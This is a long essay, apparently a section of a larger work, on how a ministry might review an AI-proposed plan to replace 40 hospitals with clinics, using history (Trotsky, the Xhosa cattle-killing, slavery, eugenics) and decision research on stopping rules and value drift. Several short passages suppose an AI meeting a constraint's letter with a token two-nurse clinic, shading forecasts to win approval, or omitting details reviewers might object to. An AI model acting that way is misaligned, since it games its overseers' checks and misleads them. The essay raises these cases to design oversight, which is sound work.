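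The comparison with the slave is a good objection to judging an act with no regard to its purpose, but a much weaker defence of what Trotsky himself had done. In 1919 he signed a decree that allowed the Bolsheviks to hold the relatives of army commanders as hostages, in case the commanders turned traitor. The comparison doesn't fit these relatives, who had put nobody in chains. Trotsky wrote that the decree led to almost no executions, took full responsibility for it, and added that hundreds of thousands of lives would have been saved if the revolution had been less generous from the start. That number serves the same purpose as the clinic plan's 40,000, and nobody can check it, because it describes a history that didn't happen.

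Trotsky did set limits. In the essay's closing passage, which Workers Vanguard reprints, he rejects means that try to make the masses happy without their participation or teach them to worship leaders. By that standard the grain brigades were plainly wrong. But he left revolutionaries to judge which means were acceptable, and they had the strongest reasons to approve their own.

The American philosopher John Dewey had led the inquiry that cleared Trotsky of the charges at Stalin's show trials. In his reply, *On Their Morals and Ours* (1938), he agreed that only consequences can justify means, but objected that Trotsky hadn't examined the consequences. Trotsky said that a means is permissible if it "really" leads to the liberation of mankind, but then deduced the means, class struggle, from a supposed law of history. Dewey compared this to a doctor who deduces the only possible treatment from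 a favourite law of biology and sees no need to find out what it does to patients. He distinguished the end people have in mind, which guides their action, from the result their action produces. Only the result can show that they chose the right means, however sincere they were. Dewey didn't rule out class struggle, but he wanted evidence that it would lead to liberation.

According to Novack (1965), Trotsky meant to answer Dewey but never found the time. Dewey had the stronger argument, though his test is demanding to apply.

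Kopelev saw the consequences of the seizures every day, but he interpreted them through his theory. If a child was hungry, he concluded that the father must be hiding grain. Reviewers also can't apply Dewey's test to the clinic plan until hospitals have closed, because the effects of the closures can't be observed before then. In the meantime, they have to rely on what happened to patients when other governments closed hospitals.

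### Rules for people who misjudge exceptions

Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) defends rules by their consequences. He suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. If so, the feeling that an exception is justified is poor evidence that it is. People should therefore follow rules such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe", because they will do worse by their own standards if they make exceptions whenever it seems right.

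The evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument holds for any steady bias towards seeing exceptions as justified, such as Kopelev's pride in teaching old farmers their business.

Yudkowsky doesn't apply the principle to a society of AIs that make well-calibrated estimates, and he doubts that power would corrupt a well-designed AI. If the AI that wrote the clinic plan claimed to fit that description, its reviewers couldn't confirm it. Training on human approval can also bias an AI's forecasts even if the AI doesn't seek power.

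Consequentialists have long objected that rigid rules can also lead to deaths. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" for obeying a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. The oral polio vaccine has prevented millions of cases of paralysis, but the weakened live virus in it paralyses roughly one child in every few million given a first dose. A rule against any programme expected to harm someone would have forbidden the vaccine. The clinic plan could be a similar case. At the 41% chance of success estimated earlier, it would save about 1,600 lives on average, allowing for the deaths if it failed. A ministry that refuses the plan on principle should admit that it is giving up this expected benefit.

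R. M. Hare answered in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that a being with perfect knowledge and no bias could judge every case on its merits, but that people should mostly follow sound general principles, chosen in calmer moments. The dispute then depends partly on how often an exception that looks right is right. A plan like this one gains 37,000 lives if it works and loses 23,000 if it fails, so refusing all such plans saves lives on balance if fewer than 38% of them work. An estimate of 41% for one attractive plan is too close to that threshold to justify much confidence that accepting it would be better.

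### Constraints for the clinic plan

The ministry should write its constraints before anyone sees the plan, while nobody has a reason to bend them. For example, it could rule that no hospital may close until its replacement is treating the same patients. That is better than "No reform may cause a death", which would be useless because it would forbid the polio vaccine and probably every hospital closure.

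Suppose that obeying the constraint would prevent 2,400 of the 3,000 deaths, the ones caused by closing hospitals too early, but would delay the reform by two years. If the plan works, the delay would lead to 4,000 deaths. With a 41% chance of success, the expected number is about 1,600. The constraint therefore saves lives on balance unless the plan's chance of success is above 60%.

An AI that knows its plan must include a replacement may satisfy the wording of that constraint by opening a clinic with two nurses, so people have to judge whether the clinic is a real replacement. Reviewers will also find harms that nobody foresaw, so they should be free to add constraints during the review, with written reasons, but not to loosen existing ones.

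Next, someone outside the panel should rewrite the plan without the promised benefits. The new version would say that the ministry will close 40 hospitals in three years and that 3,000 more people will die. Reviewers would then mark each step they normally forbid. This alone can't decide whether to approve the plan, because surgery would also look monstrous if nobody mentioned that it cures people. But it makes reviewers notice what they are being asked to permit. Nobody seems to have tested the method on AI plans.

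Reviewers should then ask who would bear the risk. About 6.7 million people live in the 40 districts if all districts are the same size, so the average risk of dying in the transition is about one in 2,200. If half the deaths occurred in five mountain districts with a total of 500,000 people, the risk there would be one in 333. An eighty-year-old living there would face that risk and probably not live to see the first benefit in year ten.

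These patients can't each sign a consent form, and a national vote would let city voters decide for people in the mountains. The ministry could instead tell the five districts the risk, ask each one separately, and let them keep their hospitals if they refuse. Some people would still be outvoted by their neighbours, but this is much closer to consent than anything Dubyna was offered.

Some exceptions will be justified. If engineers find that a hospital could collapse, the ministry should move the patients out before a new clinic is ready. A separate body with no members from the reform team or the review panel should decide such cases. It would ask whether the danger is near, whether an independent channel confirms it and whether a less harmful remedy exists. It would approve the hospital move within a day, but would not grant an exception for a benefit that starts in year ten. If the body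 grants exceptions every month, the ministry should rewrite the constraint between reviews, when no plan is waiting for approval.

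## Approving in stages, with stopping conditions set in advance

A plan can meet every constraint and still go wrong when people carry it out. To limit the damage, a ministry can approve the plan one stage at a time, with a stopping condition for each. A stopping condition is an observable result, fixed before approval, that ends or reverses the plan. Putting a date on the promised benefit isn't enough. In 1856 and 1857 the Xhosa of southern Africa saw the same prophecy fail on one date after another, and many kept killing the cattle they lived on.

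### The Xhosa cattle-killing

The Xhosa lost land to the Cape Colony in the wars of 1812 and 1819, and in 1847 Britain annexed about half of their country. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) describes how imperial troops burned Xhosa crops and took Xhosa cattle in another war, from 1850 to 1853. A lung disease then reached the herds from a ship carrying Friesian bulls. Nobody had a cure, and the disease killed as many as 100,000 cattle, including every animal some owners had.

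In April 1856 a teenage girl called Nongqawuse began to prophesy that the dead would rise, bringing healthy cattle and plenty of food. She said that men who had died long ago had met her by a river and promised this if the Xhosa killed all their cattle, destroyed their stored corn and planted nothing. She and her uncle Mhlakaza took visitors to the river to see the "new people" waiting in the water. Some visitors left convinced that she was a fraud, but the Xhosa king, Sarhili, believed her and used his great moral authority to support the order to kill the cattle.

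Nongqawuse first set mid-August as the date when the dead would rise. They did not rise then, or in November, January or February, and the movement ended only after a last disappointment in May 1857. Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, estimates that about 85% of Xhosa men killed their cattle, that 400,000 animals died and that 40,000 people starved. At least 40,000 more left home to look for food, and nearly all the remaining land went to white settlers and the colony's black allies.

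After the August failure, Sarhili explained that people had been selling their cattle instead of sacrificing them, so believers began to sacrifice them first. For a short time they also urged whites and Christians to join in. The explanation that lasted was that the new cattle could not rise until every old one was dead, so believers could blame any delay on the unbelievers, the roughly 15% of men who refused to kill theirs. After each failure, believers turned on their neighbours instead of the prophecy. They tried to kill the unbelievers' cattle and destroy their gardens, and Peires describes the result as almost a civil war.

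Nobody could prove this promise false until the last cow was dead, and by then it would be too late to save any cattle. A man who had killed half his herd also had a strong reason to kill the rest, because he would get his cattle back only if the prophecy was true.

Peires tested several explanations of who believed and who didn't. Cattle-killing followed the disease almost everywhere, and the only chiefdom that took no part at all was one the disease never reached. Chief Feni opposed the killing even after the February failure, then began in April when his own cattle fell ill. But the Mfengu, allies of the colony, lost 90% or more of their cattle, and nearly all refused to kill. Hostility to the British doesn't explain the split either, since men who had fought in the last war were on both sides. Believers borrowed Christian ideas, while many unbelievers trusted diviners. In some families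 the father believed and the son didn't, and in others it was the reverse. Women mostly supported the killing, though some resisted it.

He settled on an explanation suggested by the Xhosa's own words for the two parties. Believers were "soft", meaning that they put the community before themselves, and unbelievers were "hard", or stingy. He thought the hard party was mostly men who had prospered through trade with the colony and no longer shared their food as custom required. The evidence for this is thin. In one chiefdom, six of the 28 second-rank councillors (21%) were unbelievers, compared with 5 to 10% of all men. But in another, seven of the ten great councillors gave in and killed their cattle.

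Historians still dispute the causes. The colony's governor, George Grey, blamed a conspiracy by the chiefs to start a war, while most Xhosa in the 1980s blamed a plot by Grey. Timothy Stapleton later argued that commoners were rebelling against their chiefs. The figures are also rough. Peires estimated the 85% from the drop in the number of men in seven badly affected chiefdoms during 1857, assuming that nearly all the men gone by December were believers. The figure of 400,000 cattle comes from an official's letter of January 1857, four months before the movement ended.

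The Xhosa ruined themselves mostly by staying committed to a false prediction, which a reviewer with sound values could also do. They are a poor example of people abandoning their values for a promised future. Sacrificing cattle was an established way of putting things right after a misfortune, and they already believed that the dead remained close to their families. By their own standards of generosity, the believers were behaving better than the men who kept their herds, though the attacks on neighbours and relatives are harder to reconcile with those standards.

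### What usually follows a failed prediction

The best-known study of the question suggests that failure makes believers more zealous. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area. Martin predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. When nothing happened, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had previously avoided. Festinger and his colleagues attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that events contradict. Winning converts would ease that discomfort by making the belief seem true.

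Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, checked this account against the researchers' own notes in a newly unsealed archive. The group had been recruiting for months before the date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had published the prophecy in a magazine, announced a book, and told some visiting boys that only 144,000 people would be saved. The group broke up soon after the date passed, and none of the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings defends the prediction.

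The researchers had also helped to cause the events they reported. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He then confessed doubts to Laughead, who responded with a speech about faith. When Riecken came back and said his doubts were gone, Martin brightened and began writing the message about the cancelled flood.

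Given this, the book is not good evidence that a failed prophecy makes believers recruit. It is less clear that Martin's followers simply admitted they were wrong. Kelly says Martin recanted, citing her statement to a magazine that she hadn't really expected saucers to pick her up physically. But in the same article, Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted, which saves the prediction by changing its meaning.

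Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argues that groups seldom fall apart over a failed date, because the prediction is only one part of what they believe and do together. They usually decide that the event took place invisibly. Members of the Universal Link expected a visible nuclear event by Christmas 1967, and a year later one of them explained that an outpouring of cosmic energy had fulfilled the prophecy. Melton also describes two other responses, which the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt had identified: setting a new date and blaming someone for interfering. The Xhosa believers did both. Lorne Dawson, who reviewed the later studies in 1999, called their results mixed but concluded that many groups survive (quoted in Aphelis' *If six o’clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes*).

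Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that survivors are overrepresented in the research because collapsed groups are harder to find. He found that even among recorded cases, the most common outcome was the end of the group. Of five groups that Melton had counted as survivors, two broke up at once, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Kelly also found that groups did better when their prophecy rested on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than a leader's own revelations. The Lubavitch movement in Judaism fits this pattern. *What Really Happens When Prophecy Fails* reports that its members maintained their high level of outreach after their leader died without revealing himself as the Messiah.

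Kelly is probably right that a failed prediction usually damages a group of volunteers, who can stop coming to meetings. But a health ministry pays its staff and receives its budget whether or not they believe in the reform, and most of its patients have nowhere else to go. So the clinic plan could continue for years after everyone involved had lost faith in it.

### Why managers don't stop

Companies have a similar problem with failing projects. When people put more into a losing course of action because they chose it, psychologists call it escalation of commitment. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students played a finance officer dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some had made an earlier funding decision themselves, and others learned that someone else had made it. Students whose own choice had gone badly gave the part they had chosen about $13 million of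 the next $20 million, compared with less than $10 million in the other groups.

This result has not held up well. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no such effect among 365 participants, who invested more in projects that looked more promising. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for the effect. Personal responsibility may matter less than Staw thought, at least in an exercise where participants have no career or reputation at stake.

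The most useful study for a ministry is *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997), which tested ways to get decision-makers to stop a failing project. In it, senior executives decided whether to continue with a failing new product, and most leaned strongly towards continuing. Better information did little to change this, and neither did having them commit at launch to stopping rules they had written themselves. The most effective remedies were committing them to a rule set for them in advance and bringing in a new person to make the decision. The evidence for bringing in a new person is weaker, because FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of replications, lists a mixed result from a 2022 study of that remedy by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt.

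### What to settle before each stage

The Xhosa had dates, but nobody had agreed beforehand what a missed date would mean. Before each stage of a plan begins, the ministry should write down the result it will measure, the date, the source of the figures, and what it will do if the result is bad. The executives' experience suggests that someone outside the reform team should write the stopping condition. An AI that misses the date and proposes a later one should have to submit a new plan for full review.

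A named official should be required to stop the plan when the condition is met. Sarhili was probably best placed to call off the killing, but he had backed it from early on. The ministry should pick someone who neither proposed nor approved the reform. It can also make each approval expire at the end of its stage, so that the reform stops unless somebody approves the next stage.

The ministry should decide in advance not to accept incomplete adoption as an excuse for a plan's failure. The excuse is sometimes true, since measles, for example, can keep spreading if 15% of people go unvaccinated. But the vaccine still protects most people who receive it, so doctors can see whether it works long before everyone has had it. Anyone planning a vaccination campaign also knows that some people will refuse. If a plan fails because 15% of people behaved as people usually do, it was a bad plan, and its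 author should have forecast the result at a realistic level of cooperation.

The ministry should take reversible steps before irreversible ones. A closed ward can reopen if its equipment is still there and its nurses are still under contract. If keeping a hospital ready costs $20 million a year, two hospitals would cost $80 million over two years, or just over 1% of the clinic plan's $6 billion budget.

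After each stage, new reviewers should decide whether the plan continues to the next. They should see the results before they read the earlier panel's reasons for approving the plan. Members of that panel know things the newcomers don't, so they should answer questions, but they shouldn't vote.

### Two hospitals first

The clinic plan could start by replacing two of the 40 hospitals, including one in the mountains, where trouble is most likely. The ministry then has to choose what to count. Each district normally has about 1,500 deaths a year, so the two have about 3,000, and chance alone often moves that total by 50 or more. The earlier estimate of the plan's chances assumed that a failed reform would cause 1,000 extra deaths a year across the 40 districts, which is 25 per district, or 50 in these two. If the ministry set a limit on total deaths that a harmless reform would exceed in only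 5% of years, a reform causing 50 extra deaths would exceed it in only about 23% of years.

The ministry would do better to follow the patients most likely to suffer. Suppose that each hospital used to treat 5,000 seriously ill people a year, of whom 5% died within a month. If all 50 extra deaths occurred in this group, its death rate would rise to 5.5%, and the ministry would have about a 73% chance of detecting the rise from a year's figures. The table shows how many patients it would have to follow for a 90% chance of detecting increases of different sizes.

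| Death rate after the change | Extra deaths a year for each hospital | Patients needed | Time with two hospitals | Extra deaths by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 25 | 16,900 | 20 months | 85 |
| 6% | 50 | 4,400 | 5 months | 44 |
| 7% | 100 | 1,200 | 6 weeks | 24 |

A rise in the death rate to 6% would cause as many deaths each year as the plan is supposed to prevent. The first stage has to last nearly two years to detect even the smallest increase in the table. Under its stopping condition, both hospitals would reopen and no others would close if more than 891 of the first 16,900 patients died within a month. A harmless reform would exceed that limit 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 871 would catch about 98% of reforms that raise the rate to 5.5%, but it would also stop a harmless one about 18% of the time.

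The ministry shouldn't wait 20 months to notice a rise to 7%, so it also needs checks after six weeks and five months. If each of the three checks has a 5% chance of stopping a harmless reform, the chance that at least one of them does so could be as high as 15%. An epidemic would raise the death rate everywhere, so the ministry should set a formula beforehand that adjusts the limits to the rate in the 38 districts still waiting for the reform.

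The plan predicts extra deaths during the handover, so this count should begin once the handover is over. If the clinics open before the hospitals close, as the ministry requires, the prediction falls to 600 deaths for all 40 hospitals, or 30 for these two, which is few enough for doctors to investigate one by one. A separate limit of 40 deaths during the handover would allow for chance, since deaths would exceed it only about 3% of the time if the prediction was right.

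The figures must include patients who never reached a clinic. They must also come from a source independent of the clinics, or a clinic could lower its reported death rate by listing mild cases as serious.

Starting with four hospitals instead of two would halve the waiting time. It wouldn't increase the number of extra deaths before detection, because that depends on how many patients the ministry has to follow, but it would leave twice as many hospitals to reopen. Even a successful first stage couldn't show that the benefit promised for year ten will arrive. It also couldn't show that the country has enough nurses for 40 districts, since two clinics can hire the best ones. The next stage, of perhaps eight hospitals, would need a condition on nursing posts as well as deaths.

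### Plans that pay off only when completed

The AI might object that two clinics can't show what 40 would do, because its diagnostic system improves as more clinics share their records. That could well be true, but then the AI should say before the first stage how much worse two clinics will perform, and the ministry can adjust the limit if evidence supports the claim. The AI shouldn't be able to raise the objection for the first time after deaths have gone up.

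Some plans bring no benefit until they are complete. A half-built bridge is no use for crossing a river, and when Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, it couldn't start with a tenth of its drivers. Even so, engineers can test a bridge's foundations before they build the deck, and Swedish officials could check that the new road signs were in place before the day of the switch. A sound plan usually has early results like these, which would look different if the plan was going to fail. If a plan's author can't name any, reviewers should approve it only if the country could withstand losing everything the plan requires, because they won't know whether it is failing until all of that is gone.

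### The cost of waiting

The earlier estimate was that closing all 40 hospitals without a test would save about 1,600 lives on average, given a 41% chance of success. If the plan works, a two-year first stage would mean 4,000 deaths that immediate closure would have prevented. But if that stage catches 90% of failures and wrongly stops 5% of successes, the average saving rises to about 11,400 lives, because the ministry usually avoids the 23,000 deaths that a failed national reform would cause.

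This assumes that a failing reform will fail early and in the first two districts. If only half of failures showed up that way, the average saving would be about 6,000. The first stage is worth the delay if it catches more than about 17% of failures.

If a plan is very likely to work, delaying it for a test would cause more deaths than the test would prevent. If the first stage catches 90% of failures, this happens once the plan's chance of success passes about 78%. Reviewers of the clinic plan have no grounds for such a high estimate, since the starting estimates based on similar past projects were only 20 to 45%.

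## Telling moral learning from being led away from one's values

All of these safeguards protect the values reviewers start with, some of which may be wrong. John Newton captained English slave ships in the early 1750s and later wrote that he had felt no scruple about it at the time. He left the sea because of illness, became a clergyman, and in 1788 published a pamphlet condemning the trade. As a captain, he would probably have rejected the values he came to hold, but he had excellent reasons for the change, so it wasn't value drift.

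Whole electorates can change in the same way. In 1959 about two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted rejected women's suffrage in national elections. In 1971 about two-thirds approved it. Reviewers who treated every change of values as corruption would have held Switzerland to the 1959 result.

### What visions are good for

Abolitionists asked people to give up a value they held for respectable reasons. Many Britons thought the state must not take property from its lawful owner, and colonial law made enslaved people property. Parliament still honoured this value in 1833, when it freed most slaves in the empire and voted £20 million in compensation to the owners but nothing to the people it freed. Suffragists asked men to give up the idea that a husband voted for his whole household. Popper and Berlin had good reason to fear promises of a perfect society. But a reviewer who consults only accepted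 values can't find out that one of them is unjust. A picture of people living differently can help the reviewer notice, because people who grow up with a practice seldom think of it as a choice.

The German philosopher Ernst Bloch made an unusually long case for such pictures in *The Principle of Hope*. He argued that the world is unfinished, and that daydreams, art and religion all express hope for something better. As Ruth Levitas explains in *Marxism, Romanticism and Utopia*, Bloch separated abstract utopias, which console people with wishes, from concrete ones, which anticipate a future that people could bring about. But Levitas points out that he gave no criteria for telling them apart. He badly needed some, because he believed that utopia was emerging in the Soviet Union and in East Germany, where he moved in 1949. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Bloch*,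 he was briefly East Germany's leading philosopher before Marxist ideologists turned against him. He left for West Germany in 1961, the year the Berlin Wall went up.

Visions are probably most useful when they compete. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* imagined a socialist society in which industrial armies do the work. William Morris replied with *News from Nowhere* (1890), which describes a future where work is a pleasure. Levitas quotes Morris's objection that people should aim to reduce the pain of labour, whereas Bellamy wanted to reduce the amount. A table of working hours would not have shown that disagreement. Reviewers of the clinic plan could likewise ask the AI and a group of district nurses each to describe a patient's last week under the reform. If only the nurses mention somebody sitting at the bedside, the reviewers have found something that the count of 40,000 lives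 leaves out.

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright preferred to study what he called real utopias, working institutions that already achieve part of an ideal. The Schumacher Center for a New Economics lists some of his examples, including the Mondragon co-operatives in Spain and Porto Alegre in Brazil, where residents help decide how the city spends its money. Wright judged alternatives by whether they were desirable, viable and achievable, according to *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2011), a blogger's summary of his book of the same name. A plan can pass one test and fail another. Nearly everyone wants fewer deaths, and the clinics might open on time, but they could still fail because their nurses leave. Critics can also inspect an institution that already exists. Fagor, Mondragon's well-known appliance maker, went bankrupt in 2013, and anyone who wants to copy the model can find out why.

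### Does imagining a better society make people act or escape?

In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) tested Levitas's idea that utopias can move people to change their society, criticise it or escape from it. In one experiment, 201 Americans answered questions about their society, most of them after describing the best society they could hope for. Those who had described one were more willing to work for change, for example by volunteering or giving money (4.76 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). They were also less satisfied with their society (2.61 against 3.18) and less inclined to think it fair. They were not significantly more drawn to daydreaming and other kinds of escape.

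Earlier surveys of 341 people in the United States and Britain found that people who liked utopian thinking were also more drawn to escape. Fernando and colleagues suspect that some people daydream more than others, which would explain the link without either habit causing the other.

A further experiment, with 197 people, varied the order in which participants described an ideal society and their own. Those who described only the ideal, or the ideal first, became more critical and more willing to act than those who described only their own society. Those who described their own society first and the ideal second did not differ detectably from those who described only their own. The researchers propose that an ideal has to come first to serve as a standard for judging the present.

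This gives some indirect support to having reviewers read the facts of a plan before its vision. A reviewer who begins with a glowing account of the clinics may judge the existing hospitals to be worse than they are. However, reading the facts first might also have weakened the dissatisfaction that abolitionists were right to arouse. The experiments differ greatly from plan review, because participants invented their own utopias and reported only what they intended to do. The groups were also small, and the researchers calculated that the experiments had only a 56% chance of detecting a fairly small effect.

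### Why readers may reject a good future

It is hard to describe a utopia that people find attractive. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recounts showing descriptions of utopias to several hundred people, none of which got an average rating as high as 4 out of 5. He thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because everyone seems to live the same way, and alien because they lack things that people would miss about their own lives but can't easily name. He adds that a description of today's world might have horrified most people a thousand years ago, although he thinks today's world is probably much better than theirs.

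Reviewers might therefore turn down a good reform because its description disturbs them. A clinic that monitors patients' breathing at night could save many lives and still sound sinister. An AI trained on approval could learn to avoid this reaction by leaving out details. In the description that scored best in Karnofsky's survey, everyone would be free, rich and fulfilled, with strong friendships, but there was hardly any detail about how anybody would live. If reviewers find nothing to dislike in a vision, they should check whether it includes enough detail for them to object to.

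People also tend to prefer what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of Californian electricity customers who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% preferred the reliable service.

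Bostrom and Ord propose a remedy for status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People who think it would be bad to increase something consider whether it would also be bad to decrease it. If they think it would, they have to explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. If they can't, they have reason to suspect this bias. Bostrom and Ord's example is human intelligence. Many people object to raising it by safe genetic engineering, but hardly anyone would want to lower it.

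A reviewer who opposes closing even two of the 60 district hospitals could ask whether opening two more would also be a mistake. There may be a good reason to keep exactly 60, such as the country having just enough surgeons for them, or 60 may only be the number an earlier government could afford. Bostrom and Ord accept that high transition costs or serious risks can justify making no change, and that the test is less decisive for very large changes, such as going from 60 hospitals to 20. They also set aside moral constraints, so the test doesn't answer someone who objects to knowingly letting 3,000 patients die.

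They deal with transition costs by using a different thought experiment. Suppose a poison in the water supply was about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people took a permanent enhancement to make up for it. If the poison later disappeared, hardly anyone would want to put it back to stop people becoming cleverer. A reviewer can do the same by imagining that an earthquake destroyed the 40 hospitals years ago and AI-run clinics have served those districts since, then asking whether to close the clinics and rebuild the hospitals. A reviewer who would leave the clinics alone doesn't object to them as such, and should focus on the deaths in the transition. If the reviewer would rebuild, they prefer hospitals whichever came first, and status quo bias is less likely to explain that view.

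### Why a whole future is harder to judge than a plan

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think people can easily approve a future that has lost most of its possible value. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of their paper *No Easy Eutopia*, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, nature thrives, and wars have ended. This future could still fall far short of the best one if, for example, its people are wrong about how many people there should be or which activities to ban.

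The argument treats the value of a future as the product of several factors. With ten factors, a society that gets nine exactly right but manages only 5% on the tenth achieves 5% of what it could have, while one that manages 80% on all ten achieves about 11%. Proponents of the argument cite factory farming, in which tens of billions of animals a year live in misery. They think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. Someone in 1800 who read an account of modern medicine and wealth would probably have approved of our world without asking how we treat farm animals.

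The main objection to MacAskill and Moorhouse's view is their own intuition. They would want to choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. On their definition of value, this preference implies that the common-sense utopia is worth more than a tenth of the best future. They conclude that the intuition is mistaken, because they find the moral theories that would support it implausible. Some of those theories put a low limit on how much good a future can contain, so that a common-sense utopia comes close to the maximum. But if such a theory counts good and bad separately, using even one part in 10^22 of all resources for bad things could keep a future from being mostly great. If it subtracts the bad from the good first, a tiny change in the balance can turn a future no better than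 extinction into a nearly ideal one. These are real difficulties, but people's judgements about such theories are hardly more reliable than the intuition MacAskill and Moorhouse want to reject.

The researcher Carl Shulman raised a practical objection in reply to the summary. If a future's value depends on a great many things all going right, fixing one of them still leaves nearly all the value lost. He would rather protect futures in which people tend to get things right anyway. MacAskill answered that this depends on the number of factors, since improving one of five matters more than improving one of a hundred.

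A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* compares society to a ship on an uncharted sea and would rather improve the ship than steer for a small island it will probably miss. Moorhouse says in the same thread that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be wildly better than today.

Reviewers don't need to settle this dispute, because they can approve a plan without approving a whole future. If the clinic plan has a flaw in something that someone monitors, such as the death rate in the mountains, officials can find it and change course. But a whole future can have a flaw that nobody thinks to ask about, even if the flaw didn't come from a search for futures that win approval. If an AI asks a ministry to commit the country to a way of life for centuries, the ministry should approve at most the early steps that it can check and undo.

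### Signs of learning, and how they fail

Abolition and women's suffrage are easy examples of moral learning because they won and most people now share their values. Eugenics was also a reform movement with a vision of a healthier society, and many educated people supported it. Under its influence, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. In 1927 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilise a young woman named Carrie Buck. Reviewers therefore need signs that distinguish moral learning from drift and don't depend on what later generations will think.

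A change of values is more likely to be learning if it survives the best case against it. Nobody made that case for Buck. Her lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had helped to govern the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and he called no witnesses. But a wrong belief can also survive strong opposition, as Kopelev's faith in the party survived his father's accusations. A reviewer may also abandon a sound value because a skilled debater, human or AI, has an answer to every objection.

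Time away from the persuader helps remove passing impressions, as the experiments on UK policies suggested. But eugenic laws stayed in force for decades, so a lasting conviction isn't necessarily right. Good lessons also fade, and someone who gives up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse may start eating it again within weeks without having found any reason to.

Reviewers could also ask whether they would defend the change to the people it would make worse off. An official who would be ashamed to explain the 3,000 deaths to families in the mountains has probably excused something they still think is wrong. This question would not have stopped Kopelev, who defended the seizures to the people whose grain he was taking. The people made worse off also can't have a veto, because slave-owners would have used one to block abolition. Some of those affected, such as animals and people not yet born,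 can't reply.

A change in values that depends on a false belief should disappear once the person learns the truth. Virginia's case relied on the claim that Buck, her mother and her baby were all mentally deficient, but the child later made her school's honour roll. Yet a false belief can also lead someone to a sound value. Olaudah Equiano's account of being kidnapped in Africa as a boy turned many British readers against the slave trade. The scholar Vincent Carretta later found records suggesting that Equiano may have been born in South Carolina. Even if he was, those readers were still right about slavery. Values can also drift without any false belief, for example through months of working with mortality tables.

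Some disagreements would remain even if a change in values met every criterion. Moorhouse describes people who think a great future must keep recognisably human values, and others who think it must have radically different ones. They could agree on every fact about a change and still disagree about whether it was a loss.

### Measuring change in the clinic plan's reviewers

Reviewers can't rely on memory to notice a change in their values, so the ministry should record those values before anyone reads the plan. Each reviewer could divide 100 points among preventing deaths, care for the dying, access for remote districts, patients' consent and cost. They should also answer a few concrete questions, such as how many lives a reform would have to save each year to justify leaving dying patients without a nurse. Four weeks after reading the plan, and after some time on other work, they would answer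 again without seeing their first answers.

The ministry also needs a comparison group. It could find 24 qualified officials, draw 12 by lot to review the plan, and ask the other 12 the same questions at the same times without showing them the plan. If a hospital scandal in the news changes everyone's priorities, both groups' answers will shift in similar ways.

Suppose both groups start by giving care for the dying an average of 20 points. Four weeks later the reviewers give it 12 and the comparison group gives it 19, a difference of 7 points. If one person's answer typically moves by about 10 points between sittings for no particular reason, groups of 12 would differ by at least that much about one time in ten by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 7 points, the ministry would need more than 30 people in each group. Few reviews involve that many, though a standing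 panel could combine its results over several plans.

Even a clear difference would show only that the plan changed what reviewers care about, possibly for the better. The questions will also miss any value that nobody thought to list. So the scores are mainly useful for deciding whom to talk to. If one official's points for care of the dying have fallen from 30 to 5, the chair can ask why. The official might say that families in the pilot district preferred to have dying relatives at home, with a nurse on call. Someone can check that with the families, and a nurse from one of the 40 hospitals can argue the other side. If the claim holds up and the official could explain the new view to a dying patient's daughter, this is probably learning. If the official can only say that the bedside nurse seems unimportant next to 40,000 lives, it looks much more like drift.

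Each reviewer should then judge the plan twice, by the values they recorded beforehand and by the ones they hold now. If it passes both times, nobody needs to settle which set is right before approving it. If it passes only by the new values, the ministry should take no step it can't reverse until it has examined the change. It could still replace two hospitals if it keeps both ready to reopen and this smaller step also passes by the old values. Officials who work on that first stage for two years may come to care about the reform's success for its own sake, which is another reason to have new reviewers decide on the next stage.

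This caution prolongs harm when the existing arrangement is causing it. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually. British ships took several hundred thousand more captives from Africa before Parliament banned the trade in 1807. If the clinic plan's reviewers come to think the present hospitals are failing the mountain districts, the ministry should set a date for deciding whether they are right.
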